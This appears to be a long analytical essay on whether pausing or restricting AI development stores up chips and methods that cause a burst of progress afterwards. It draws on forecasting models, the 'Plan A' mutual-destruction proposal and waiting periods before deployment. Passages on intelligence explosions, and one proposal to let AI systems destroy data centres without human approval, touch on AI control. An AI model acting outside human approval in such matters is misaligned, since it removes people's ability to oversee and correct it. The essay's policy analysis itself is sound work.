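The top row of the table describes an odd pause, in which developers are not allowed to train at all but keep buying chips and finding better methods as quickly as before. A limit on the largest runs might come close to this if it allowed small experiments, but a strict ban on AI research would not.

Software is harder to predict because researchers find most improvements by running experiments, which need computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in a model of the "time horizon", a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a task AI agents can complete, timed by how long it takes people. Since 2019, both time horizons and computing power have grown at steady exponential rates. If computing power also drives the discovery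 of better methods, then growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in computing power, and halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of time horizons. A pause that stopped the growth of research computing as well as training would therefore eventually stop the growth of S. Whitfill and colleagues offer only limited experimental evidence for this, and their model assumes that AI cannot drive software progress by itself.

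Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a similar view in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause greatly reduces both work on capabilities and the computing power for experiments. But he also thinks governments would find it much harder to stop algorithmic research than to monitor large data centres, because the research doesn't need the same expensive and conspicuous equipment. If so, a pause is more likely to slow algorithmic progress than to stop it.

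Some people argue that a limit on computing power could even speed up the search for efficient methods. Researchers who know they won't get more chips have a stronger reason to look for fundamentally more efficient ways to train models, and a few of those methods might work even better at large scale once the limit ended. Stein-Perlman was sceptical. He argued that developers already have every reason to look for such methods, and that some improvements become available, or worthwhile, only in larger models. If he is right about larger models, a pause would be less productive than ordinary research even if nobody restricted small experiments. But some ideas may also remain only partly tested until the first large training run after the pause.

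Growth theorists also disagree about how much a given stock of chips would speed up progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing power that a lab puts into research, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, close to the fivefold growth in the hardware-only row above. Yet after a one-year pause, progress restarts at twice its former speed for a given level of capability, compared with five times in the flow model.

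In the flow model, training output grows in proportion to the size of the cluster, which is reasonable for a single run. Gan models the whole research process, where doubling the resources usually yields less than double the results. In his model, only computing power accumulates during a pause, because better methods arrive only as capability advances. With his numbers, a lab working at full speed needs 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If the lab paused for a year at the beginning and then returned to its usual allocation of computing power, it would need about 11 months after the pause. It would finish roughly five months late, recovering more than half of the lost time without anything like a fiftyfold burst.

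### Lifting a pause in stages

If a regulator let progress run at no more than k times its normal speed after a pause, how long would catching up take? Let the pause have length D. After a further time t, the old trend has moved on by D + t, measured in years of normal progress, while the developer has covered kt. Setting the two equal gives

t = D/(k − 1)

If progress after a one-year pause is capped at twice normal speed, a developer needs one year to catch up. It needs six months with a cap of three times normal speed, two years at 1.5 times, and ten years at 1.1 times. If the cap, k, is 1, the developer never catches up.

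This assumes the developer could always have gone faster than the cap, which stops being true near the end of the catch-up in the flow model. For example, if hardware and software both grew during a one-year pause and the cap is twice normal speed, then about ten months after the pause ends the developer is within a factor of two of the old trend and can no longer reach the cap. A year after the pause ends, it is still about four weeks behind. If only hardware grew during the pause, the developer can never recover more than about five months of the lost year, so D in the formula should be the recoverable time, not the length of the pause.

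The formula also partly supports Belrose's objection to phasing out a pause. Any catching up requires k to be above 1, so progress must for a while be faster than it would have been without the pause. This matters less when k is small, because two years at one and a half times normal speed would give people much more time to react than a few weeks at five or ten times. The political part of the objection is harder to answer, since a phase-out works only if governments keep to it.

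A cap on computing power may not hold progress to the speed a regulator intends. Suppose software became ten times as efficient during the pause, and the regulator then allowed developers as much training hardware as they had used before it. Progress would restart at ten times its normal speed. To hold it to twice normal, the regulator would have to start at a fifth of the old hardware level and raise the limit from there. It would also need to know how much software had improved, which developers might not want to reveal. Stein-Perlman recommended thinking about what follows a limit before imposing it, and preferred either a limit that rises gradually or safety checks on each training run to a limit that simply ends after a while. The AI Futures Project prefers the term "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability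 arrives, so the target is the result rather than any single input.

A lab doesn't have to use its extra chips to go faster. Gan gives an exact version of this point, which he calls the replay identity. If a lab normally puts half of its computing power into capability research, and its total quadruples while it waits a year, it could then follow its old path month for month with only an eighth of its computing power. It could put the rest into safety research or serving customers. Progress would be a year late throughout, with no burst. This takes a rule or a strong commitment, though, because a lab with eight times the computing power it needs to follow its old path has a strong commercial reason to go faster.

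Investors might slow scaling after a pause even if no regulator does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather increase spending in tenfold steps, checking the returns after each, than risk a thousandfold increase that might be wasted. This would hardly matter after a one-year pause, because a fivefold increase in hardware fits within a single step. After a three-year pause, at the illustrative rate, developers would have more than a hundred times as much hardware as before and would have to decide whether to risk it all on one run. They would already own many of the chips, so the gamble would cost less than the one Epoch describes.

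### Comparing the release with a laser pulse

M, the factor by which hardware times software grows during the pause, is the flow model's closest counterpart to the laser's inversion ratio, r. Both compare what has accumulated with an ordinary level. But a laser with r just above 1 emits a weak pulse after a long delay, while a developer with M just above 1 makes slightly faster progress than usual.

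The stores also fill differently. A laser's inversion levels off, while in the flow model each additional year of pause multiplies the initial speed of progress after the pause by 50. No real store grows like that for long, because chips wear out and rivals learn each other's methods. How quickly this happens has to be measured.

In the flow model, progress is fastest the moment the pause ends and then slows, like the current from a discharging capacitor, whereas a laser pulse peaks after a delay.

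A real developer would still show a delay. If it trains a new model from scratch, that model needs time to overtake the last one from before the pause. In the flow model, this takes about two days if both inputs grew during the pause, 17 days if only hardware did and 65 days if neither did. A larger store shortens the delay, as in a laser. But the new model improves by steady accumulation, whereas light in a laser multiplies itself, and testing and release would add weeks or months unrelated to either process. A quiet period after a pause is therefore weak evidence of a laser-like process. Measurements from inside the company would be needed to tell whether progress was speeding up during that time.

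The two cases differ even more after the peak. A laser pulse uses up its stored energy, but training a model doesn't use up the methods that went into it, and the chips are free for the next run. The developer loses only its unusual advantage of having far better methods and chips than its latest model reflects. As E grows, g falls back to its normal value and stays there. The flow model has no counterpart to the laser's dark gap after a pulse, because the speed depends only on the current ratio of inputs to effective compute.

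*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes something closer to a store that runs out. It treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three fixed pools of possible improvement. Rapid growth begins when AI reaches a fixed level of capability and ends when all the pools are empty. A developer that reaches that level having drawn less from one pool must have drawn more from the others. If a pause mainly holds back software, more of the software pool remains when rapid growth begins, and AI researchers can use up that pool fastest.

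The post adds that a developer which has just trained a model can run many copies of it on the same computers. The more it has spent on training hardware, the more copies it can use to exploit what remains in the software pool. In one simulation, tripling the rate at which investment grew beforehand raised the top speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The author expects a pause in software research to have a similar effect. He or she describes the numbers as illustrative, and much of the explosion does come from the assumption that the pools drain a hundred times as fast once AI passes the starting level. A commenter also objected that the investment pool isn't fixed, because the world keeps making more chips.

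Whether a burst of progress can sustain itself depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. Light in a laser produces more light, but in the flow equation effective compute doesn't affect T or S, so one jump in capability doesn't cause another. If better models also make researchers more productive, S grows faster after the pause, which leads to even better models. But software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so growth accelerates only if AI's contribution to research rises faster than the difficulty. That balance is a better counterpart to the laser's threshold than anything in the flow equation. A burst fades back to normal progress if the difficulty rises faster, but it could become a software-driven intelligence explosion if AI's contribution does.

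A pause doesn't create this feedback, but it could leave more unused chips and methods available when the feedback begins. The feedback also makes the effect of a pause harder to measure. In Gan's scenario, research with the most advanced AI is ten times as fast as research with the AI at the start, given the same computing power, so a lab that never pauses takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second. If progress sped up like that after a restriction ended, people would probably blame the restriction. To tell how much of the acceleration came from stored inputs, they would have to compare progress after the restriction with that of a lab that had reached the same capability without stopping.

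## Forecasting models: how large the burst could be

The largest burst anyone has quantified would come from the failure of a safety plan. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, proposes that the United States and China stop improving AI software just before it could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion, while both keep building computers. The extra computers would help people make AI safer. In July 2026 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked what would happen if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it from.

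In the Plan A scenario, software stops improving in about 2030. The stock of computing power grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson takes the middle of that range, which gives about a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it failed in 2040.

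These figures cover only the chips. Plan A lets companies look for new methods if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once, so capability would jump as well as grow faster.

This matches the Q-switched laser more closely than a ban on releases or a short training delay does. The ban on new software acts as the switch, the chip factories as the pump, and self-reinforcing AI research as the light. But under Plan A, developers would use the chips to train larger models with approved software, so AI would already have made some of the explosion's capability gains by the time the deal failed. The remaining gains would be smaller for that reason too, though they would start from systems that people had had years to study.

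### Testing the factor of 600

In 2026, forecasters using the AI Futures Project's model made a related estimate, based on the flow equation from the previous section. Their median estimate was that getting from one level of capability to another would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This assumes that the cut applies equally to experiments, the AI systems that do research and the final training runs, and that computing power then stays constant.

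To see why the answer isn't simply ten, let N be the slowdown. Suppose research effort is proportional to computing power raised to the power a, and the difficulty of finding further improvements is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power b. Now compare two labs with the same effective compute. In the flow equation, the speed of progress is g = TS/E, where T is hardware, S is software efficiency and E is effective compute. If one lab has a tenth of the hardware and progresses at one N-th of the speed, its software must be 10/N times as efficient. It has made up for its missing chips with better methods, so it has already used more of the easy ideas. Once growth has settled, software efficiency and effective compute grow at the same rate, which gives

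N = 10^a × (10/N)^b

and therefore

N = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b))

If improvements barely get harder to find, b is close to zero and only the lost research effort slows the lab, so N is about 10^a. If they get harder to find very quickly, N approaches ten. Many pairs of values would give a slowdown of six, including a = 0.5 and b = 1.25.

Replacing 10 with 10,000 in the formula gives N to the fourth power. So Davidson's multiplication is correct if a and b stay the same across the whole range. The result is very sensitive to his starting number.

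| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | Total speed-up by 2033 | A year-long explosion then takes | Total speed-up by 2040 | A year-long explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

The ends of the forecasters' interval differ by a factor of 2.3, so their fourth powers differ by a factor of 27. The growth of the chip stock is uncertain too. Even if each tenfold increase gives a speed-up of exactly five times, the total speed-up is about 240 at the slow end of Plan A's range for 2034 to 2040 and about 1,600 at the fast end.

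The sixfold estimate isn't an independent check on Davidson's estimate of five, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The forecasters polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly software progress depends on computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a different equation, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI. With labour fixed, ten times the compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute makes it 63 times as fast. But AIs that do research run on computers, so labour could grow as well. If it also grew 10,000-fold, progress would be 10,000 times as fast, and a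 year-long explosion would be over in 53 minutes. Nobody could train and test even one new model in that time, so the equation can't hold at that scale, though it may describe today's labs well.

### Why the returns would probably shrink

The sixfold estimate applies to a lab that loses computing power. A lab with a tenth of its usual chips lacks something it badly needs, while other things are more likely to hold back a lab with 10,000 times as many. Even for a single tenfold cut, the forecasters accepted that the relationship might not stay constant if the cut came today. When they simulated a cut two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median slowdown fell to about fivefold.

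Some research steps also take time however many chips a lab owns. A commenter on Davidson's argument gave the example of a task whose result arrives a week after the attempt, so nobody can learn from the first round of attempts until then. Training has a similar limit, because many of its steps have to happen in order. If such waits make up 1% of a year-long explosion, or less than four days, a 25-fold speed-up in everything else becomes 20-fold overall, and a 625-fold speed-up becomes only 86-fold. If the waits make up 5%, the overall speed-ups are 11-fold and 19-fold. The cavity lifetime similarly limits how short a laser pulse can be.

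Gradually shrinking returns would have much the same effect. If four successive tenfold increases made research five, four, three and two times as fast, research would end up 120 times as fast, but the first two increases alone would still make it 20 times as fast. So the estimate for 2033 is fairly robust, but the one for 2040 is not. This should reassure supporters of Plan A only a little, because an explosion 20 times as fast would still fit a year of progress into about 18 days.

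No single project would own all the chips either. Forethought puts the United States' share of the world's computing power in 2040 at 35% under Plan A and China's at 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. If the world total grew 10,000-fold, American computing power would grow about 4,400-fold and China's 25,000-fold. Davidson worries about this spread as much as about the explosion's top speed, because many more companies and countries could start a fast explosion on their own. Each would also have a reason to move first if it suspected another was about to.

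All of this assumes that AI research can sustain an explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone cannot drive one, though they call this assumption contestable. In their model, putting a large stock of chips to use would produce a single jump. Progress would then settle at a pace set by chip growth, which in Plan A is slow by the late 2030s.

Davidson thinks the danger is greatest if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the chips built up under Plan A could then make one possible. In laser terms, the extra chips would lift AI research above its threshold. If an explosion were coming anyway and were already almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster would change little.

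Shorter restrictions would store much less. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, which limits how long an American restriction could last without a deal. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the chip stock would grow fivefold in that time. If each tenfold increase in chips brings a fivefold speed-up, an explosion after the restriction would be about three times as fast as one before it. The forecasters' interval for the speed-up, 3.5 to 8, gives a range of 2.4 to 4.3 times as fast.

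### Destroying the stock, or never building it

The AI Futures Project accepts that stored computing power is dangerous. *How to pace the US frontier* warns that the excess from an international agreement "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". In Plan A, the group's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one country secretly started an intelligence explosion, the other would destroy the machines before the explosion was complete.

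How well this works depends partly on the speed-up. A country that notices an explosion after three days still has time to act if the explosion takes two weeks, but not if it takes 14 hours. Davidson adds that the cheating country could copy its models and methods to safety before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

Davidson is most concerned that governments would not carry out the threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack because the attacker expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country that enforces the deal can expect to lose its own data centres, so the same logic discourages enforcement. Both countries would also keep some chips in protected storage, in the proportions they had before the deal, so mutual destruction would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.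 The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, or the cheater could rebuild quickly, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval.

His alternative is to ban building new data centres and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would leave far fewer spare chips to feed an explosion. But progress through software may be less safe in itself. Developers with plenty of chips can get high capability from very large models that reason in readable text, while those with few may need smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. Better software is also easier for secret projects to steal than a data centre full of chips. Companies could reduce this risk with tighter security, or by choosing methods that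 work well only on very large or specialised computers.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. He prefers to start with software because governments could change course later. They could build more data centres if software progress proved too dangerous, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing ones. This is a good argument even if the factor of 600 is wrong, because it requires only that a large stock of chips be dangerous and hard to get rid of.

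Maxime Riché had already argued in 2023 that unused software improvements were a particular danger. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats possible improvements as pools that run out, and it favours using up the software pool early, as Davidson's alternative would. Its numbers can't be used to estimate how large a burst would be, however. Riché chose the rates at which the pools drain so that rapid growth would begin close to 2040, and warned that the post, which took 33 hours, might be wrong in important ways. The effect of scale is also much weaker than in Davidson's calculation. The software pool drains in proportion to the fourth root of training investment, so 10,000 times the investment drains it only ten times as fast. Riché checked the direction of the result against a larger forecasting model and found the same trend, but did not regard that as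 confirmation.

### A six-week delay in pretraining

Anthropic's own restriction is much smaller. The company delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

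Lifland estimates a setback of only two to three days, assuming that research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, it can use six more weeks of improvements, and perhaps more chips, which makes up for most of the lost time.

This recovery requires only a small burst. At the previous section's illustrative growth rates, hardware times software grows by a factor of about 1.6 in six weeks. If all training had stopped for that long, progress would restart at 1.6 times its normal speed and average 1.3 times normal over the next three months. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell this from an ordinary good quarter.

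The delay may also matter little because pretraining may not be limiting progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. If so, there would be hardly any lost time to recover.

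Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. He and Lifland can both be right, because the delay may well let a rival release a better model first even if it barely changes when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

A longer limit on pretraining would leave more capability to release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models that predict text better than the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In response, Larsen and colleagues said they expect companies to keep finding better methods that they couldn't yet use, unless the rules also restricted research. If the limit ended, or if a company broke it, companies no longer held to it could catch up very quickly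 and return to something close to the original trend.

They still support the proposal. They argue that a burst makes a restriction harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that a limit that lasts or ends gradually may never produce a burst. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

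### Waiting before a model does research

A waiting period before internal deployment lets training continue, unlike a limit on pretraining. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes this design partly because delaying training would create an algorithmic overhang. The proposed wait begins at 10 days and could rise to 90.

Lifland estimated how such waits would affect two milestones. The earlier is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best human researchers, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

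| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months for 60 to 90 days | about 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the wait of 60 to 90 days, he assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which he considered generous. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from versions of the same forecasting model.

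Companies can't recover this time as Anthropic can after its pretraining delay, because the wait applies to every new model and slows research each time. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one. During a wait of L days, researchers who still have the old model do only L/k days' worth of work at the new speed, so they lose

L × (1 − 1/k)

days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs seven days. If it makes research only 20% faster, the wait costs little more than two. This is why Gould and Bostock find such modest delays: researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

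The loss adds up over successive models. Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. If each one doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait for each would lose 42 days in total, close to Gould and Bostock's figure of 37. The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 180 days, well above their 126. Their figure is probably lower because researchers make so much progress with the old model during a long wait that they need fewer new models, and so fewer waits, to reach the same level.

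All these estimates also depend on how close the explosion is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that matches the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If that AI takes much longer to arrive, a 14-day wait for each model will hold back less research progress, because each model will probably speed up research by a smaller factor. A government that wanted to stop just before an explosion, as Plan A proposes, might also have to act about three years earlier than Davidson's calculation assumes.

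Even a 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide, but the burst when it ended would also be small. Research would speed up by whatever advantage the newest model had over the old one, and a longer wait would make that advantage larger. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new model arrived every three months and each one doubled research speed, lifting that rule would make research eight times as fast.

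### Moving chips away from research

A company can also slow down by using fewer of its chips for research on capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The remaining computing power would serve customers or go to other work, such as safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland (Lifland's name on the forum LessWrong) and romeo (2026) find such caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately while a waiting period does more in the long term.

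The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before the cap, so a limit of 15% cuts that share by a factor of about 4.3. The forecasters' median estimate is that a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, which implies that the company's progress would be about three times slower under the cap. But the company would still own every chip and could move them all back to research as soon as the cap ended.

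Suppose the company's total computing power grew fivefold during a one-year cap. By the same rule, moving the chips back would eventually make research about 11 times as fast as it had been under the cap, which most people would call a burst. But the company would go through the same stretch of capability only 3.5 times as fast as it would have with its original computing power and no cap. The rest of the apparent acceleration comes from the end of the slowdown.

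## Measurements: what builds up during a restriction and what drains away

The forecasts above assume that chips keep arriving and methods keep improving while developers hold back. Researchers have estimated the pace of both in ordinary times, and how quickly rivals match a new model. Nobody has measured these rates under a real restriction, so we have to infer how a restriction would change them.

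### Would the chips keep coming?

Chip makers are still raising their output quickly, though more slowly than at the start of the AI boom. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year. The stock can't keep growing faster than deliveries for long, because its growth rate eventually falls to theirs.

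So if chip building continued as before, the world would have about three times as much computing power after a one-year restriction. The fivefold growth in the earlier examples is closer to what a leading developer achieves by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

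Chip makers would still have plenty of customers if developers couldn't train new models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, so these five developers used at most about two fifths of it. OpenAI divided its share roughly evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, only about a tenth of its research computing went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

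If those proportions are typical, a ban on final training runs would free about 5% of a developer's computing power. A ban on all research at the five companies would free about a fifth of the world's. Other buyers would probably take the freed chips quickly. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The bigger risk to the supply is a loss of confidence among investors, who fund much of AI companies' spending. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading developers feared they had bought too little computing power. A few months earlier, people had worried that technology companies were spending far too much. A restriction that made new models less profitable could revive that worry.

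However, its effect on deliveries would take time to appear. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and deploying it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five.

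The one-year figure is uncertain. The same article later gives an estimate of eight months for each tenfold increase and describes four months as plausible. Epoch also expected longer lead times to slow investment, but OpenAI has since committed to spending about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

Even so, most chips that arrived in the first year of a pause would have been ordered before it began, so a short pause would barely affect supply. During a long pause, investors might cancel data centres and factories. The resulting shortfall could arrive after the pause ended and slow progress just when developers were free to go faster. AI progress would then dip after its burst, as a laser's output does, but because of cancelled orders rather than an exhausted store.

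### How much is in store now?

The AI boom may have started with an overhang. Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was already done on computers.

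Newman writes that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, but his own doubling time of seven months would give less than 200-fold growth by May 2026, when he was writing. Epoch's figures still support the general story, since growth in deliveries was very fast in 2023 and then slowed. Deliveries kept rising, though, so nothing like the laser's dark gap followed. The lack of a product that made so many AI chips worth buying had held production back, so we can learn little from this surge about what happens when a regulation ends.

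By May 2026, the surplus had become a shortage. AI companies were tightening limits on use, and rents for four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply after years of decline. Newman also cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

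Hardly any chips are idle, but the busy ones still count towards the compute overhang because developers could move them to training. If a developer uses 5% of its computing power for final training runs, it could in principle make them ten times as large by giving up all its experiments, or twenty times as large by also cutting off its customers. Without experiments it would stop finding better methods, and without customers it would lose its revenue, so only an emergency or an enormous expected gain would justify this.

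A restriction could add to stored capability, but less easily than the growth models assume. While demand for computing power exceeds supply, chips that a developer can't use for training will go to customers, perhaps under long contracts, and the developer will have to get them back when the restriction ends.

### Methods that need large training runs

Estimates of how fast AI software improves vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year for pretraining alone, and 3.5-fold to tenfold a year when the estimates include later stages of training.

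The earlier example of a one-year pause used the tenfold figure for software growth and fivefold growth in hardware, so hardware times software grew by a factor of 50 during the pause. With threefold growth in software and 2.5-fold growth in chips, that factor would be 7.5. In the flow model, progress would then average 3.5 times its normal speed over the three months after the pause, not much below the earlier 4.5. But normal progress is also slower at these lower growth rates, so effective compute would rise about sixfold in those three months, compared with about eightyfold in the earlier example.

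This arithmetic treats a better method as equally helpful in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time. Most had individually made training less than twice as efficient. Even with all the improvements, the small transformer was only about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design.

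They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage rose from about eightfold to 29-fold as they required better predictions, which take more computation. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

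The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The study covers innovations only up to 2023, so it leaves out recent gains from reinforcement learning.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. The rule for dividing computation is a better example of this than the transformer. At the sizes researchers first tested, the old and new rules worked almost equally well, and the difference became large only in bigger runs. Under a strict enough limit on training, nobody would have had much reason to replace the old rule. The transformer's eightfold advantage, by contrast, would have been noticeable even to researchers limited to small runs.

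Methods that depend on scale may also be useless without more chips. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training computation. For an extreme case of scale dependence, Cunningham and colleagues use

C = min(A, T) × T

so better methods help only until A reaches T. Suppose A and T are equal when a limit on training begins. If both triple before it ends, the next large run is nine times as capable under either formula. If only the chips triple, both formulas give a threefold gain. But if only the methods improve, the usual formula gives a threefold gain and the extreme one gives none.

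A limit on the size of training runs would store only the methods that need larger runs. Developers would use methods that work at any scale in the runs they were still allowed, so AI would keep improving and those gains would not build up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that need larger runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. Under a limit, they would have more reason to look for methods that work within it. So a limit on size would probably store less software progress than a ban on all training that left other research free.

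### If computing power for research stops growing

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues can be used to estimate how much software would improve under a restriction that also covered research. Let A be software efficiency and E the computing power for experiments. They assume that

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find and λ reflects how much extra computing power helps. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate. The length of task that AI can complete depends on A multiplied by training computation, which is why it grows in proportion to computing power in their model.

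Suppose a restriction holds E constant. For simplicity, let β be 1, and let software initially improve at a rate of 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. After one year, software is 2.3 times as efficient as at the start, instead of the 3.5 times it would have reached on the old trend. After two years it is 3.5 times as efficient instead of 12, and after five years about 7 times instead of more than 500. New improvements add the same amount of efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. Unlike a laser's inversion, the store of methods never levels off, but it falls further behind the old trend each year.

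Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of different sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods. If their model is right, the logarithm of task length should rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after they corrected for an uneven balance between model size and training data. The lines levelled off slightly at the top.

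The result supports the link between training computation and task length. It doesn't show that the search for better methods depends on computing power, and that dependence determines the size of the software store. It also doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because both families are transformers and so should improve with scale at a similar rate.

Whitfill and colleagues also used OpenAI's spending plans to forecast the effect of slower growth in computing power after about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. This slowdown wouldn't lead to a burst later, because the missing chips would never have been made.

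Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to a software-driven intelligence explosion, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They calculate that progress could sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

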